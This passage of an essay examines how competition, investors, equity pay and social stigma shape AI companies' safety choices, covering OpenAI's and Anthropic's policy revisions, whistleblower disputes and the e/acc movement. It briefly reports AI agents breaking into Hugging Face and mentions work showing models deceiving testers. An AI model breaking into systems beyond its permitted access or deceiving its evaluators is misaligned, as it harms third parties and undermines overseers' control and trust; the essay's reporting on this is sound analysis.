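Google's later results also count against the simple view that competition penalises the developer who slows down. Its search revenue rose to about $175 billion in 2023 and $198 billion in 2024. Google lost its chance to define the chatbot, but it kept its main business and later built models that competed with OpenAI's. Its most visible setback came after it hurried. A start-up without Google's advertising income might not have recovered from either mistake, the delay or the rush.

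Anthropic is a cleaner test because it had no search engine to protect. By its own account, it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It didn't offer Claude to the public until March 2023, when ChatGPT was already a household name. Anthropic was then a small company and might have struggled to serve millions of users anyway, but holding Claude back very probably lost it a chance at the consumer market.

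Shazeer and De Freitas profited from leaving Google. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire them. That autumn a mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, in the case that a federal court later allowed to proceed. The founders were therefore rewarded for their speed before any court could decide who should pay for the harm.

### What the safety policies say about rivals

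Companies rarely admit that competition weakens their precautions, but two have allowed for it in their published policies. One is OpenAI, whose *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

The full policy allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards because a rival's unprotected model could raise the danger to the world so much that those safeguards would make little difference. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from another company's model, blocking the same request on ChatGPT protects fewer people. To relax its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. To avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", it must also remain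 more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time, and 80,000 Hours later summed up the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." 80,000 Hours presents those words as a quotation of OpenAI's rule, but they don't appear in the policy, and they omit every condition. The conditions matter because, if two companies followed the same rule, neither could use the other's cuts to justify becoming the less careful of the two, so they couldn't lower each other's safeguards step by step. Both could still lower their safeguards most of the way to the level of a third, reckless company. OpenAI itself would also judge whether the overall risk had increased, which is hard to do impartially while losing customers.

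Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to stop developing or releasing a model that crossed certain risk thresholds without adequate safeguards. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the new version meant the company would no longer pause work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one, or if Anthropic believed it had no lead over its competitors. This is close to the rule in the race model, where the size of a team's lead limits how many safety precautions it can take.

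The newspaper's headline gives only part of Anthropic's explanation. The company also said that governments had been slow to act and that the "policy environment has shifted toward prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth". It had apparently hoped that its promise would be followed by rules for everyone, but none had come. The best argument for the change is that if only the most careful company stops, less careful ones will build the most advanced systems. The best argument against it is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company's business, and Anthropic withdrew the promise for just those cases. In the same week, the company was risking contracts by resisting pressure from the US Department of Defense to loosen its limits on military use of Claude, so it hadn't given up every precaution that could hurt its business.

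Both companies did slow some of their work later in 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that their September pause in training and evaluation came "at a real competitive cost". They complained that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, and asked for shared standards so that cautious firms wouldn't be at a disadvantage.

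As a first step, OpenAI published figures for its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. This may not help much. In the race model, teams that know each other's capabilities are more dangerous than teams that know nothing. Perplexity measures capability, whereas OpenAI said it lacked information about its rivals' precautions. Outsiders also can't verify the figures, because OpenAI calculated them with its own internal code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out.

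The companies can't agree among themselves to slow down without legal risk. Lawyers have warned that American courts might treat such an agreement as an illegal restriction of output, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Dario Amodei asked the government to consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, while OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, thought the companies didn't need one.

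A pause may also set a developer back further in future. OpenAI says that its AI agents do about three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. 80,000 Hours argues that if a rival's AI could eventually do all the research, a company that paused for a month could fall several months behind. The argument is sound if automation speeds up research that much, which nobody yet knows.

### How a lapse becomes routine

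In the race model, teams knowingly give up safety to gain speed. Organisations can also become less careful without anyone deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, after studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that rubber seals called O-rings might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

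Engineers had seen damaged O-rings after earlier flights. At first, the people who wanted to launch were expected to prove that it was safe. But each time the shuttle came home safely despite the damage, the damage looked more acceptable, until the people who wanted to wait had to prove that a launch was dangerous. Vaughan found that the managers sincerely believed their decision was safe.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are vulnerable to the same process. They identify four causes: schedule pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, a run of successes makes people overconfident, warnings stay in one department and never reach the people who decide, and outside inspectors lose their independence. Their example of the last is Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing had modified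 an old design to compete with a new Airbus, and its own employees did much of the certification work for the regulator. AI companies likewise write most of their own safety tests, run them and decide what to do about the results.

This process could make caution unpopular even without ideology. An engineer who objects to five launches that then go well will look like a poor judge of risk, even if each launch had a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. With those odds, all five would go well about three times in four. Colleagues remember the false alarms and give the next objection less attention.

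Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three cases, all famous disasters, can show how organisations drift but not how often drift ends in disaster. They also acknowledge that AI companies talk far more about their own risks than NASA or Boeing did, and that a company that loosens a safety policy may have learned that the old rule was a bad one. They suggest distinguishing learning from normalisation by whether revisions follow new safety information or competitors' moves.

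The revisions so far are mixed evidence. OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's 2026 change both refer to competitors. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its framework and applying tougher safeguards, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and an unreleased model called Astra showed worrying skill at hacking. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and companies choose which reasons to publish.

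### A cautious company that grew

Anthropic's growth suggests that competition does not reliably punish caution. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $380 billion in February 2026, around the time it dropped the pause commitment, so most of the increase came while the stricter policy was still in force.

Amodei has long argued that a careful company can start a "race to the top". If Anthropic adopts a good safety practice and does well, customers and recruits will ask its rivals why they don't have one too. Published documents provide evidence that rivals do copy one another. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with a similar document in May 2024. In footnotes to the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports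 on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for which risks to track. OpenAI has therefore followed more careful rivals, although the same document also lets it lower its standards in response to a careless one.

Companies copy safety practices more readily when they require little sacrifice. Existing staff can write a report on a model's dangers in a few weeks, but a commitment to stop training could lose a company its lead. No other large developer had matched Anthropic's promise to pause in a way that spared Anthropic the disadvantage of keeping it, and Anthropic abandoned the promise.

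Some customers will also pay for a model developed with care. A bank or hospital that uses an AI model in its daily work wants one that rarely invents facts, follows instructions and doesn't leak private records. Anthropic concentrated on such customers after ChatGPT had come to dominate the consumer market. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in sales of model access to businesses. Its models' strength in coding probably mattered more than its safety policy, though the two aren't entirely separate, since programmers also want a model that follows instructions.

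These customers, though, are paying to avoid their own losses, not to protect strangers. Anthropic's growth also doesn't show that a company can slow down without hurting its business, because for most of that time it trained frontier models about as fast as its rivals did. Its success is good evidence that a company can talk about danger and take many precautions without losing its customers, which is more than one would expect from the way doomers are mocked.

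Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, argues that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else, InfoCom reports. A leader would prefer a slowdown that kept every developer in its current position to one it had to carry out alone. That gives it a selfish reason to ask for common rules, but the race model also gives it an unselfish one, and the request would look the same in either case.

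### The argument about China

Even if American companies could agree to slow down, Chinese ones might not. In September 2026 Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he said it would let China get ahead, and David Sacks took the same position. This argument treats the race as one between countries, which are much more hostile to each other than companies are. An American government that fears Chinese dominance may regard China's success as close to a disaster, while an American company may be able to live with a rival's success.

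The argument about Chinese competition deserves to be taken seriously. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly trained with a fraction of the computing power. Chinese developers have kept producing cheap and capable models since. If China promised to slow down, other countries would find it hard to check what was happening inside its data centres, and might not discover a broken promise until it was too late to catch up.

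Critics reply that people who keep announcing a race help create it. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier research warning that talk of a race can undermine cooperation on responsible AI. If two governments each believe the other will never slow down, each has a reason not to slow down either. Such beliefs can also be wrong. In the 1960 presidential election, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but the United States turned out to be ahead.

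China has its own reasons to want AI under control, since its ruling party tolerates no rivals and would be unlikely to accept an AI it couldn't command. Since 2023 China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, though officials are concerned with political content as well as physical danger. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country wanted to hand over that decision anyway, so this doesn't show that they could agree to limit something both of them want.

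Fast AI development in America can help China too. A Chinese developer can study a published American method, train its own model on an American model's answers, or steal a model's weights if the company that made it was in too much of a hurry to protect them. Some delays would therefore strengthen America's position. Anthropic cited better security as one reason for delaying its next model by at least six weeks.

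The race model also suggests that a leader loses its place only if it delays for longer than its lead. If American companies are several months ahead of China, they can delay for six weeks and stay ahead, but they would lose their lead in a halt of several years that China ignored. Trump's objection is therefore much stronger against a long halt by the United States alone than against the delays that American companies have made.

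## What do investors, employers and peers reward?

A company with enough of a lead to wait six weeks may still not wait, because its investors and staff have their own reasons to hurry. An investor wants a profit within a few years, an engineer has shares that could make her rich, and a founder wants other founders' respect.

### One success in twenty

A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies with money from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families. Its managers usually have about ten years to sell the shares and return the proceeds. They typically charge a yearly fee of around 2 per cent and keep about a fifth of any profit. Young companies rarely pay dividends, so the fund makes money only if somebody buys the company or its shares.

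Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 start-ups, or $100 million altogether (the figures are invented). Twelve fail and return nothing. Seven return exactly what the fund put in, which makes $35 million. The last one returns 50 times the investment, or $250 million. The fund gets back $285 million, but without that one success it would have lost $65 million. If its managers rescued three of the failures, so that each returned its $5 million, they would add only $15 million. The fund can therefore back many failures and still make money, as long as it doesn't miss the one large success.

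Suppose two founders compete for one of the $5 million investments. The first will launch immediately and has a 6 per cent chance of being the big success. The second wants six more months of testing, during which a rival may get ahead, so her chance is 4 per cent. Her testing would cut the chance that the product does $1 billion of harm to outsiders from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

| | Launches immediately | Tests for six months |
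|---|---|---|
| Fund's expected return | 6% × $250m = $15m | 4% × $250m = $10m |
| Outsiders' expected loss | 5% × $1bn = $50m | 1% × $1bn = $10m |

Choosing the faster founder gains the fund $5 million and costs outsiders $40 million. The fund's managers can make that choice without thinking caution is cowardly, because they have a duty to the people whose money they invest, and the outsiders aren't among them.

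Legal liability changes this less than one might expect. Suppose a court would make the company pay for the harm until it went bankrupt, and that successful and failing companies are equally likely to cause the harm. The fund's expected return is then $14.25 million from the faster founder (6% × 95% × $250 million) and $9.9 million from the careful one (4% × 99% × $250 million). Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so most of the $1 billion never falls on them. The careful founder would get the money only if her testing left her with at least a 5.8% chance of success.

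The fund may also want more risk than the founder does. She would lose years of work if her company failed, whereas the fund has nineteen others.

This assumes that testing makes success less likely. If hospitals bought only the tested product, testing might raise the careful founder's chance to 8 per cent, and the fund would insist on testing.

### How investors have treated caution

Founders earn respect mostly for things investors can count, and preventing a disaster doesn't add to any of them. *Beyond Tech's Power*, an undated essay from the investment firm Compound, describes how founders' status came to depend on how much money they raised, then on how fast they raised it and at what valuation, with revenue mattering more since the AI boom.

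The writer Jasmine Sun, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, told 80,000 Hours that DeepMind almost ran out of money in its early years because its founders had no product or business plan and refused to commercialise their work. Luke Nosek of the venture firm Founders Fund backed it because he believed that human-level AI was possible, while his colleague Peter Thiel and others thought the idea was crazy. The sceptics were objecting to the lack of a business, although the story is often told as one of timid investors. A reckless company with no plan would have had the same trouble. The story is also encouraging for cautious founders, because they need only one willing investor, and a fund that specialises in long shots can take a chance on an eccentric company.

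Anthropic's rise in value likewise shows that investors will invest in a company that talks about danger, at least when it also grows quickly. But neither company's example shows what happens to an ordinary founder who asks for six more months. Researchers could test this by sending investors pitches that are identical except for a planned safety delay. The arithmetic is a good reason to expect investors to rate the cautious founder lower, but it doesn't show how often they do.

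### What founders thought of regulation in 2017

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, found that the cost of rules does not fully explain why founders oppose them. In February 2017 they tried to survey 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and 691 replied. They left out 88 respondents who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. Most of the rest were millionaires. Companies that had shut down were under-represented, so the results lean towards founders who had done well.

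These founders were mostly on the left. About 75 per cent had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9 per cent Donald Trump. Some 82 per cent wanted universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and 83 per cent supported higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year. But 82 per cent also thought it was too hard to fire workers, 74 per cent wanted trade unions to have less influence, and 70 per cent opposed regulating Uber like a taxi company.

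Broockman and his co-authors also asked people which of four statements came closest to their views on whether the government should tightly regulate business and whether it should tax the wealthy to pay for social programmes. They asked political donors and the general public the same question.

| Tightly regulate business? | Tax the wealthy for social programmes? | Technology entrepreneurs | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires among the public |
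|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| No | Yes | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Yes | No | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| No | No | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The last column is based on only about 70 people, but the difference between the entrepreneurs and both groups of donors is large. "Libertarian" is a poor description of the entrepreneurs, since only 23.5 per cent agreed that the government should do nothing except provide defence and police.

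To separate principle from self-interest, Broockman and colleagues asked half of each group about Uber raising fares when demand was high and the other half about florists raising prices on holidays. Among the entrepreneurs, 93 per cent thought Uber's practice was fair and 96 per cent thought the florists' was. Most of the public, Democrats and Republicans alike, thought the florists were unfair. The entrepreneurs had nothing to gain from expensive flowers, so they seem to have been expressing a general belief in markets. Computer science students at Stanford, surveyed in March 2018, were also less supportive of regulation than biology students there, though most had no company to protect yet.

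This helps explain why founders might dislike a safety advocate who asks for a law more than one who asks for better testing. It doesn't show that they despised caution itself, since someone can think florists should set their own prices and still want an engineer to check a car's brakes.

Broockman and colleagues carried out the survey in 2017, a month after Trump first took office and nearly six years before ChatGPT appeared. Its technology questions covered drones, self-driving cars and internet companies. Some of the industry's best-known investors have since sided with Trump, but the survey can't show how many founders joined them or what the founders of AI companies think.

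### Shares and silence

Technology companies pay their staff partly in shares, which often make up most of an employee's compensation, according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024). The shares usually vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments, often over four years. Suppose an engineer joins with a grant worth $2 million and the company triples in value. If she leaves after two years, she gives up unvested shares worth $3 million. She keeps the other half, but if the company isn't listed on a stock exchange, she may be able to sell only when it lets her.

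So she has good reason to stay, to avoid being fired and to hope that nothing slows the company down. Sun has heard many people in San Francisco say that anyone without a "stake" in frontier AI will have no economic power once machines do most of the work. Some of this is joking about joining the "permanent underclass". But a friend of Sun's, a doctoral student at Berkeley, told her that about half the student's cohort were finishing early to take jobs at AI companies.

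Skilled researchers are also scarce, and companies have offered some of them pay packages worth $100 million. This scarcity gives staff power over their managers. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes one case, based on internal messages. Scarcity can also make talking about caution useful for recruiting. Sun suspects that some executives who don't care much about safety pretend to, because the researchers they want to hire do care.

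In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing their vested shares, which most people would regard as pay already earned, unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's description and Sam Altman's response.

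Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". The company apologised and removed the clause. It also released former staff from their nondisparagement agreements unless those agreements bound both sides, according to Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees*. At least one former employee said they had lost shares worth several times their family's net worth by refusing to sign. This seems to conflict with Altman's statement, unless the employee assumed the shares were gone but OpenAI had never formally cancelled them.

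The clause could silence people even if OpenAI never used it. An employee who has $3 million in vested shares and sees even a 10 per cent chance of losing them faces an expected loss of $300,000 for making a criticism that may change nothing. Outsiders therefore heard mostly from people who were already rich, owned few shares or felt very strongly, and might easily have taken these critics for cranks.

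In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a statement in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, who by then worked for Anthropic, accused Sam Altman of lying to staff about how much he had known. The accusation contradicted Altman's public account.

### Leike's resignation and the right to warn

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, the same week that the row over exit agreements broke out. He and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had led its Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. Sutskever also left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The company had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the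 time, but Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI failed to deliver this.

Leike's complaint about computing power is more informative than a general worry about AI, because AI researchers compete for it inside a company. If managers praise safety but give the computers to the product teams, ambitious researchers will notice. OpenAI responded by forming a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI announced the committee together with the start of training for its next frontier model.

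On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report something illegal, while many of the risks they feared weren't yet regulated. They asked companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay;
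- to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four who still worked there signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company who gave his name. OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

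The fourth commitment is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee may sincerely misjudge a risk, and the details she publishes could help a competitor or a criminal. The signatories partly conceded this, agreeing that once a company has an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, staff should try it before going public. They didn't say who would decide whether the process was adequate.

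California gave some AI employees limited protection in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to a bill he had vetoed. The law forbids frontier developers to punish staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The law doesn't protect employees who go to a newspaper or a non-profit organisation.

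Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, saying they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three called this a pretext and said OpenAI was punishing them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. Two of them had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

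Representative Greg Casar said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). He may be right, but a company would also fire three people it had caught leaking secrets, and outsiders haven't seen what these three shared. OpenAI says it agrees with the researchers' recommendations and will keep working with outside evaluators. It had already let METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI risks, examine its records of the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concludes that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, and the evidence supports this, since OpenAI gave that access voluntarily and could refuse it in future.

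The three researchers warned that their dismissal was frightening former colleagues. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because an engineer who doesn't know exactly what the researchers did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and the easiest solution is to have fewer of them.

### What people say at parties

Money explains why employees keep quiet, but not why a 22-year-old with no shares would avoid safety work. Jasmine Sun thinks the reason is partly social. On her website, she describes her method as interviewing AI researchers and "eavesdropping at SF house parties". She has also held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier developers, both friends and strangers.

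In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Sun said she is thinking mainly of venture capitalists and start-up founders when she calls "doomer" Silicon Valley's lowest-status label. Among founders, the word suggests someone pessimistic, suspicious of technology and unable to get things done. She said the label carries less stigma inside AI companies, where many people hold views outsiders would call doomerish.

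Some founders gain attention through what Sun calls "vice signalling". Her examples are Mechanize, which advertises that it wants to automate all human labour, and Cluely, which makes an AI assistant and invited customers to "cheat on everything". Sun worries that "very impressionable young people" see who gets admired and choose to make AI more powerful instead of making it safer.

Her informants can speak frankly because she doesn't name them, but that also means nobody can check what they said or question them again. She picks people she knows or happens to meet, so people who dislike parties presumably turn up less often in her notes. She doesn't count how many people said each thing. Her evidence about money is stronger than her evidence about stigma. People have told her that they took a job to get a stake in AI, but her claim that mockery keeps students out of safety work seems to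 be inferred from the general mood, and a student who joins an AI company for the money may never have thought about doomers.

Sun says technical safety researchers are an exception because they can still find jobs, money and respect. Their colleagues want models that follow instructions, customers won't buy models that don't, and famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have said the work matters. These researchers can put up with being "made fun of a little bit by Marc Andreessen". Sun is more worried about people in journalism and policy, who earn less, have fewer colleagues to support them, and have many peers who find belief in existential risk embarrassing. If they join an AI company to earn more, readers will reasonably suspect them of speaking for their employer.

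### Why a warning can look like weakness

Economists call an action a signal if other people use it to judge a quality they can't see directly. A signal is most reliable when people who lack the quality would find it harder to send. A slogan about replacing all human labour costs nothing to print, so it is weak evidence of a founder's ability. But it offends people, and a founder who doesn't mind offending them appears to have enough customers and investors to risk losing some. A fund looking for the one company in twenty that will return fifty times the investment has some reason to value that nerve.

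A warning is easier to misread, because an observer often can't tell whether a founder has delayed a product because it is dangerous or because it doesn't work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50 of 100 founders are able. Ten of them announce a delay because of a real danger. Thirty of the other 50 announce a delay because their product doesn't work, but they also blame safety. An investor who knows only that a founder has announced a safety delay should then put the chance that the founder is able at one in four, even though every able founder told the truth.

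If able founders realise that a delay makes them look less able, half of those who would have waited may launch anyway. Able founders would then make up only five of the 35 who still announce a delay, or one in seven. Waiting would become more embarrassing even though nobody had changed their opinion of safety.

This problem doesn't affect people whose ability is already known, such as Hinton when he began warning about AI and Paul Berg when he asked biologists to pause. A warning can also demonstrate ability. Showing exactly how a model deceives its testers takes skill that a weak engineer lacks, just as breaking into Windows does. This may be another reason for the respect Sun noticed for technical safety work. Someone who says the whole industry should slow down can be just as right, but saying so doesn't demonstrate any skill that an engineer would recognise.

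### Safety work as a career

Some safety jobs pay very well. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 a year plus shares. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of criticising OpenAI in public, and Markov also found work there. A well-known researcher can evidently criticise one frontier developer and be hired by another, though this is less help to someone whose criticism applies to all of them.

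Other people give up money to act on their concerns about AI. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares vested, to warn the public about AI. At the San Francisco picnic that Marketplace described, Matthew Khoriaty said he had turned down a software engineering job at Amazon that paid almost $200,000 a year for a fellowship at Pivotal, an AI safety non-profit, that paid a third as much. He said he thought the world was in danger and wanted to help make it safer.

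Khoriaty gave up roughly $130,000 a year, so it would be hard to accuse him of warning about AI for profit. A fellowship can lead to a well-paid research job, so he may eventually earn some of that back. But he also had peers who would admire his choice. A young engineer whose friends all work at start-ups would have had to give up the same money and then explain the decision to them.

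## How did "doomer" become an insult?

Friends at a start-up might well have called Khoriaty a doomer for turning down Amazon. The word is older than the argument about AI. In the 2000s it meant someone who expected oil to run out and civilisation to collapse, and around 2018 internet forum users gave the name to a cartoon of a young man who had given up on life.

AI safety advocates partly invited the label "doomer". They liked to ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. On April Fools' Day 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that humanity was going to fail to make AI safe and should try to die "with dignity", but many readers took the post seriously. The next month, a few pseudonymous Twitter users announced a movement for people who felt the opposite.

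### Years of hostile press

By then technology workers had put up with several years of bad publicity. Nadia Asparouhova describes their mood in *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, winter 2024). Before 2016, she writes, outsiders loved stories about young founders who got rich overnight, and people in the industry could ignore complaints about rising rents. Then politicians partly blamed technology companies for Donald Trump's election, and employees had to answer awkward questions from friends and relatives. Some felt remorse and tried to make technology more responsible, while others concluded that America had stopped valuing progress.

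Effective accelerationism came from people in the second camp. Its best-known founder, who called himself Beff Jezos, was a physicist working on machine learning at a large technology company. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon. During the pandemic, he and a handful of others talked late at night in Twitter's voice rooms, using pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. Jezos thought large companies taught talented engineers to hate themselves, and he wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes".

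AI safety advocates had little to do with most of the complaints about social media or rents, but people in the industry resented the advocates anyway. Asparouhova points out that many of e/acc's admirers didn't work on AI and were reacting to public suspicion of technology in general. The industry was used to hearing calls for caution from outsiders such as journalists, but now the warnings came from technologists, who seemed to have changed sides. E/acc's followers found this strange and disheartening, and called such people "decels", short for decelerationists.

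The founders admit that the movement began partly as a joke. In a March 2023 Twitter conversation with Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, informally transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that effective altruism was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit", hence the name. Another founder, bayeslord, said they were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, so they published only their principles. The movement's vagueness turned out to protect it from attack.

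One exchange shows that they respected people who made useful things. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, asked whether anyone could name a single Rationalist who had made something useful. Bayeslord suggested Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel.

### What effective accelerationists claim

The fullest early statement of their beliefs is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), published on 10 July 2022. Jezos and bayeslord start from physics, arguing that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and use it up, and that life and intelligence are especially good at this. They see companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as a kind of intelligence because it directs resources to whichever of them is most useful. They conclude that people should help this process along and follow the "will of the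 universe" towards larger and cleverer civilisations.

The physics is the weakest part of the argument. Even if the universe tends in some direction, that is no reason to approve of where it is going. A reader commenting under the post compared the argument to a doctor refusing to treat cancer because death feeds the soil. Jezos and bayeslord also say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", which is unlikely to reassure anyone worried about machines replacing people.

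Their argument about knowledge is much better. They borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness improves faster when its members differ more in fitness. If a hundred companies try a hundred ways of using a new technology, the good ways spread and the bad ones disappear. A regulator who makes all hundred use it the same way removes the differences that everyone could have learned from, and is unlikely to have guessed the best way. In the Twitter conversation, Jezos gave the example of Covid, when American states could try different policies and compare the results while China imposed one policy everywhere.

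Like Wildavsky's trial and error, this works only if people survive the failures, and they might not survive if even one company lost control of a sufficiently powerful AI. Jezos accepted that more variety means "more potential for downside" but thought the upside was worth it.

The founders' other serious worry was about power. In a 2019 paper, Nick Bostrom argued that if some future invention let almost anybody destroy a city, civilisation might survive only with extremely intrusive policing and some form of world government, though he also discussed the dangers of both. Bayeslord found this prospect more frightening than the technology. An authority that could stop anyone, anywhere, from training a dangerous model would need to watch a lot of computers, and a tyrant could inherit it. A law that covers only the few companies with the largest data centres avoids most of this problem for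 now, but it would have to cover more developers as training became cheaper.

People can oppose "doomers" and still value safety research. Bayeslord called alignment work valuable "reliability engineering" and said he was tired of hearing that e/acc opposed it. He only wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

### Bankman-Fried's disgrace

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's most famous donor. He said he had gone into finance to earn as much as possible and give it away, and his foundation had promised about $160 million in grants that year, some of it for AI safety. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year after the bankruptcy.

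Bankman-Fried's crimes made people warier of anyone who claimed to have calculated what was best for humanity, though the crimes have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Bayeslord said he began to take the threat of global controls seriously when he saw people like Bankman-Fried "building up some power" in politics. Many people in technology had also lost money or a job in the crash.

Critics could now condemn a long list of people by association. *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, a newsletter essay about the events of November 2023, treats "safetyists", "decels", "doomers" and "effective altruists" as different names for much the same crowd. The essay says that the groups don't overlap completely, but it mentions Bankman-Fried two sentences later.

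### Two open letters

ChatGPT came out the same month FTX collapsed, and the public suddenly wanted to know what AI might do. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't. The first thousand or so signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, and Elon Musk.

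Musk's signature did the letter some harm. He had founded his own AI company, xAI, that month, so sceptics could say that he wanted his competitors to wait while he caught up. A week after the letter, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that a six-month pause was far too short, and that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Timnit Gebru and other AI ethics researchers criticised the letter for dwelling on imaginary future minds when companies were already harming people.

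On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed it. The statement briefly made the worry respectable in Washington and London, but all three men kept building the technology. Altman had asked the Senate two weeks earlier to license powerful models, and Asparouhova reports that onlookers soon complained of regulatory capture.

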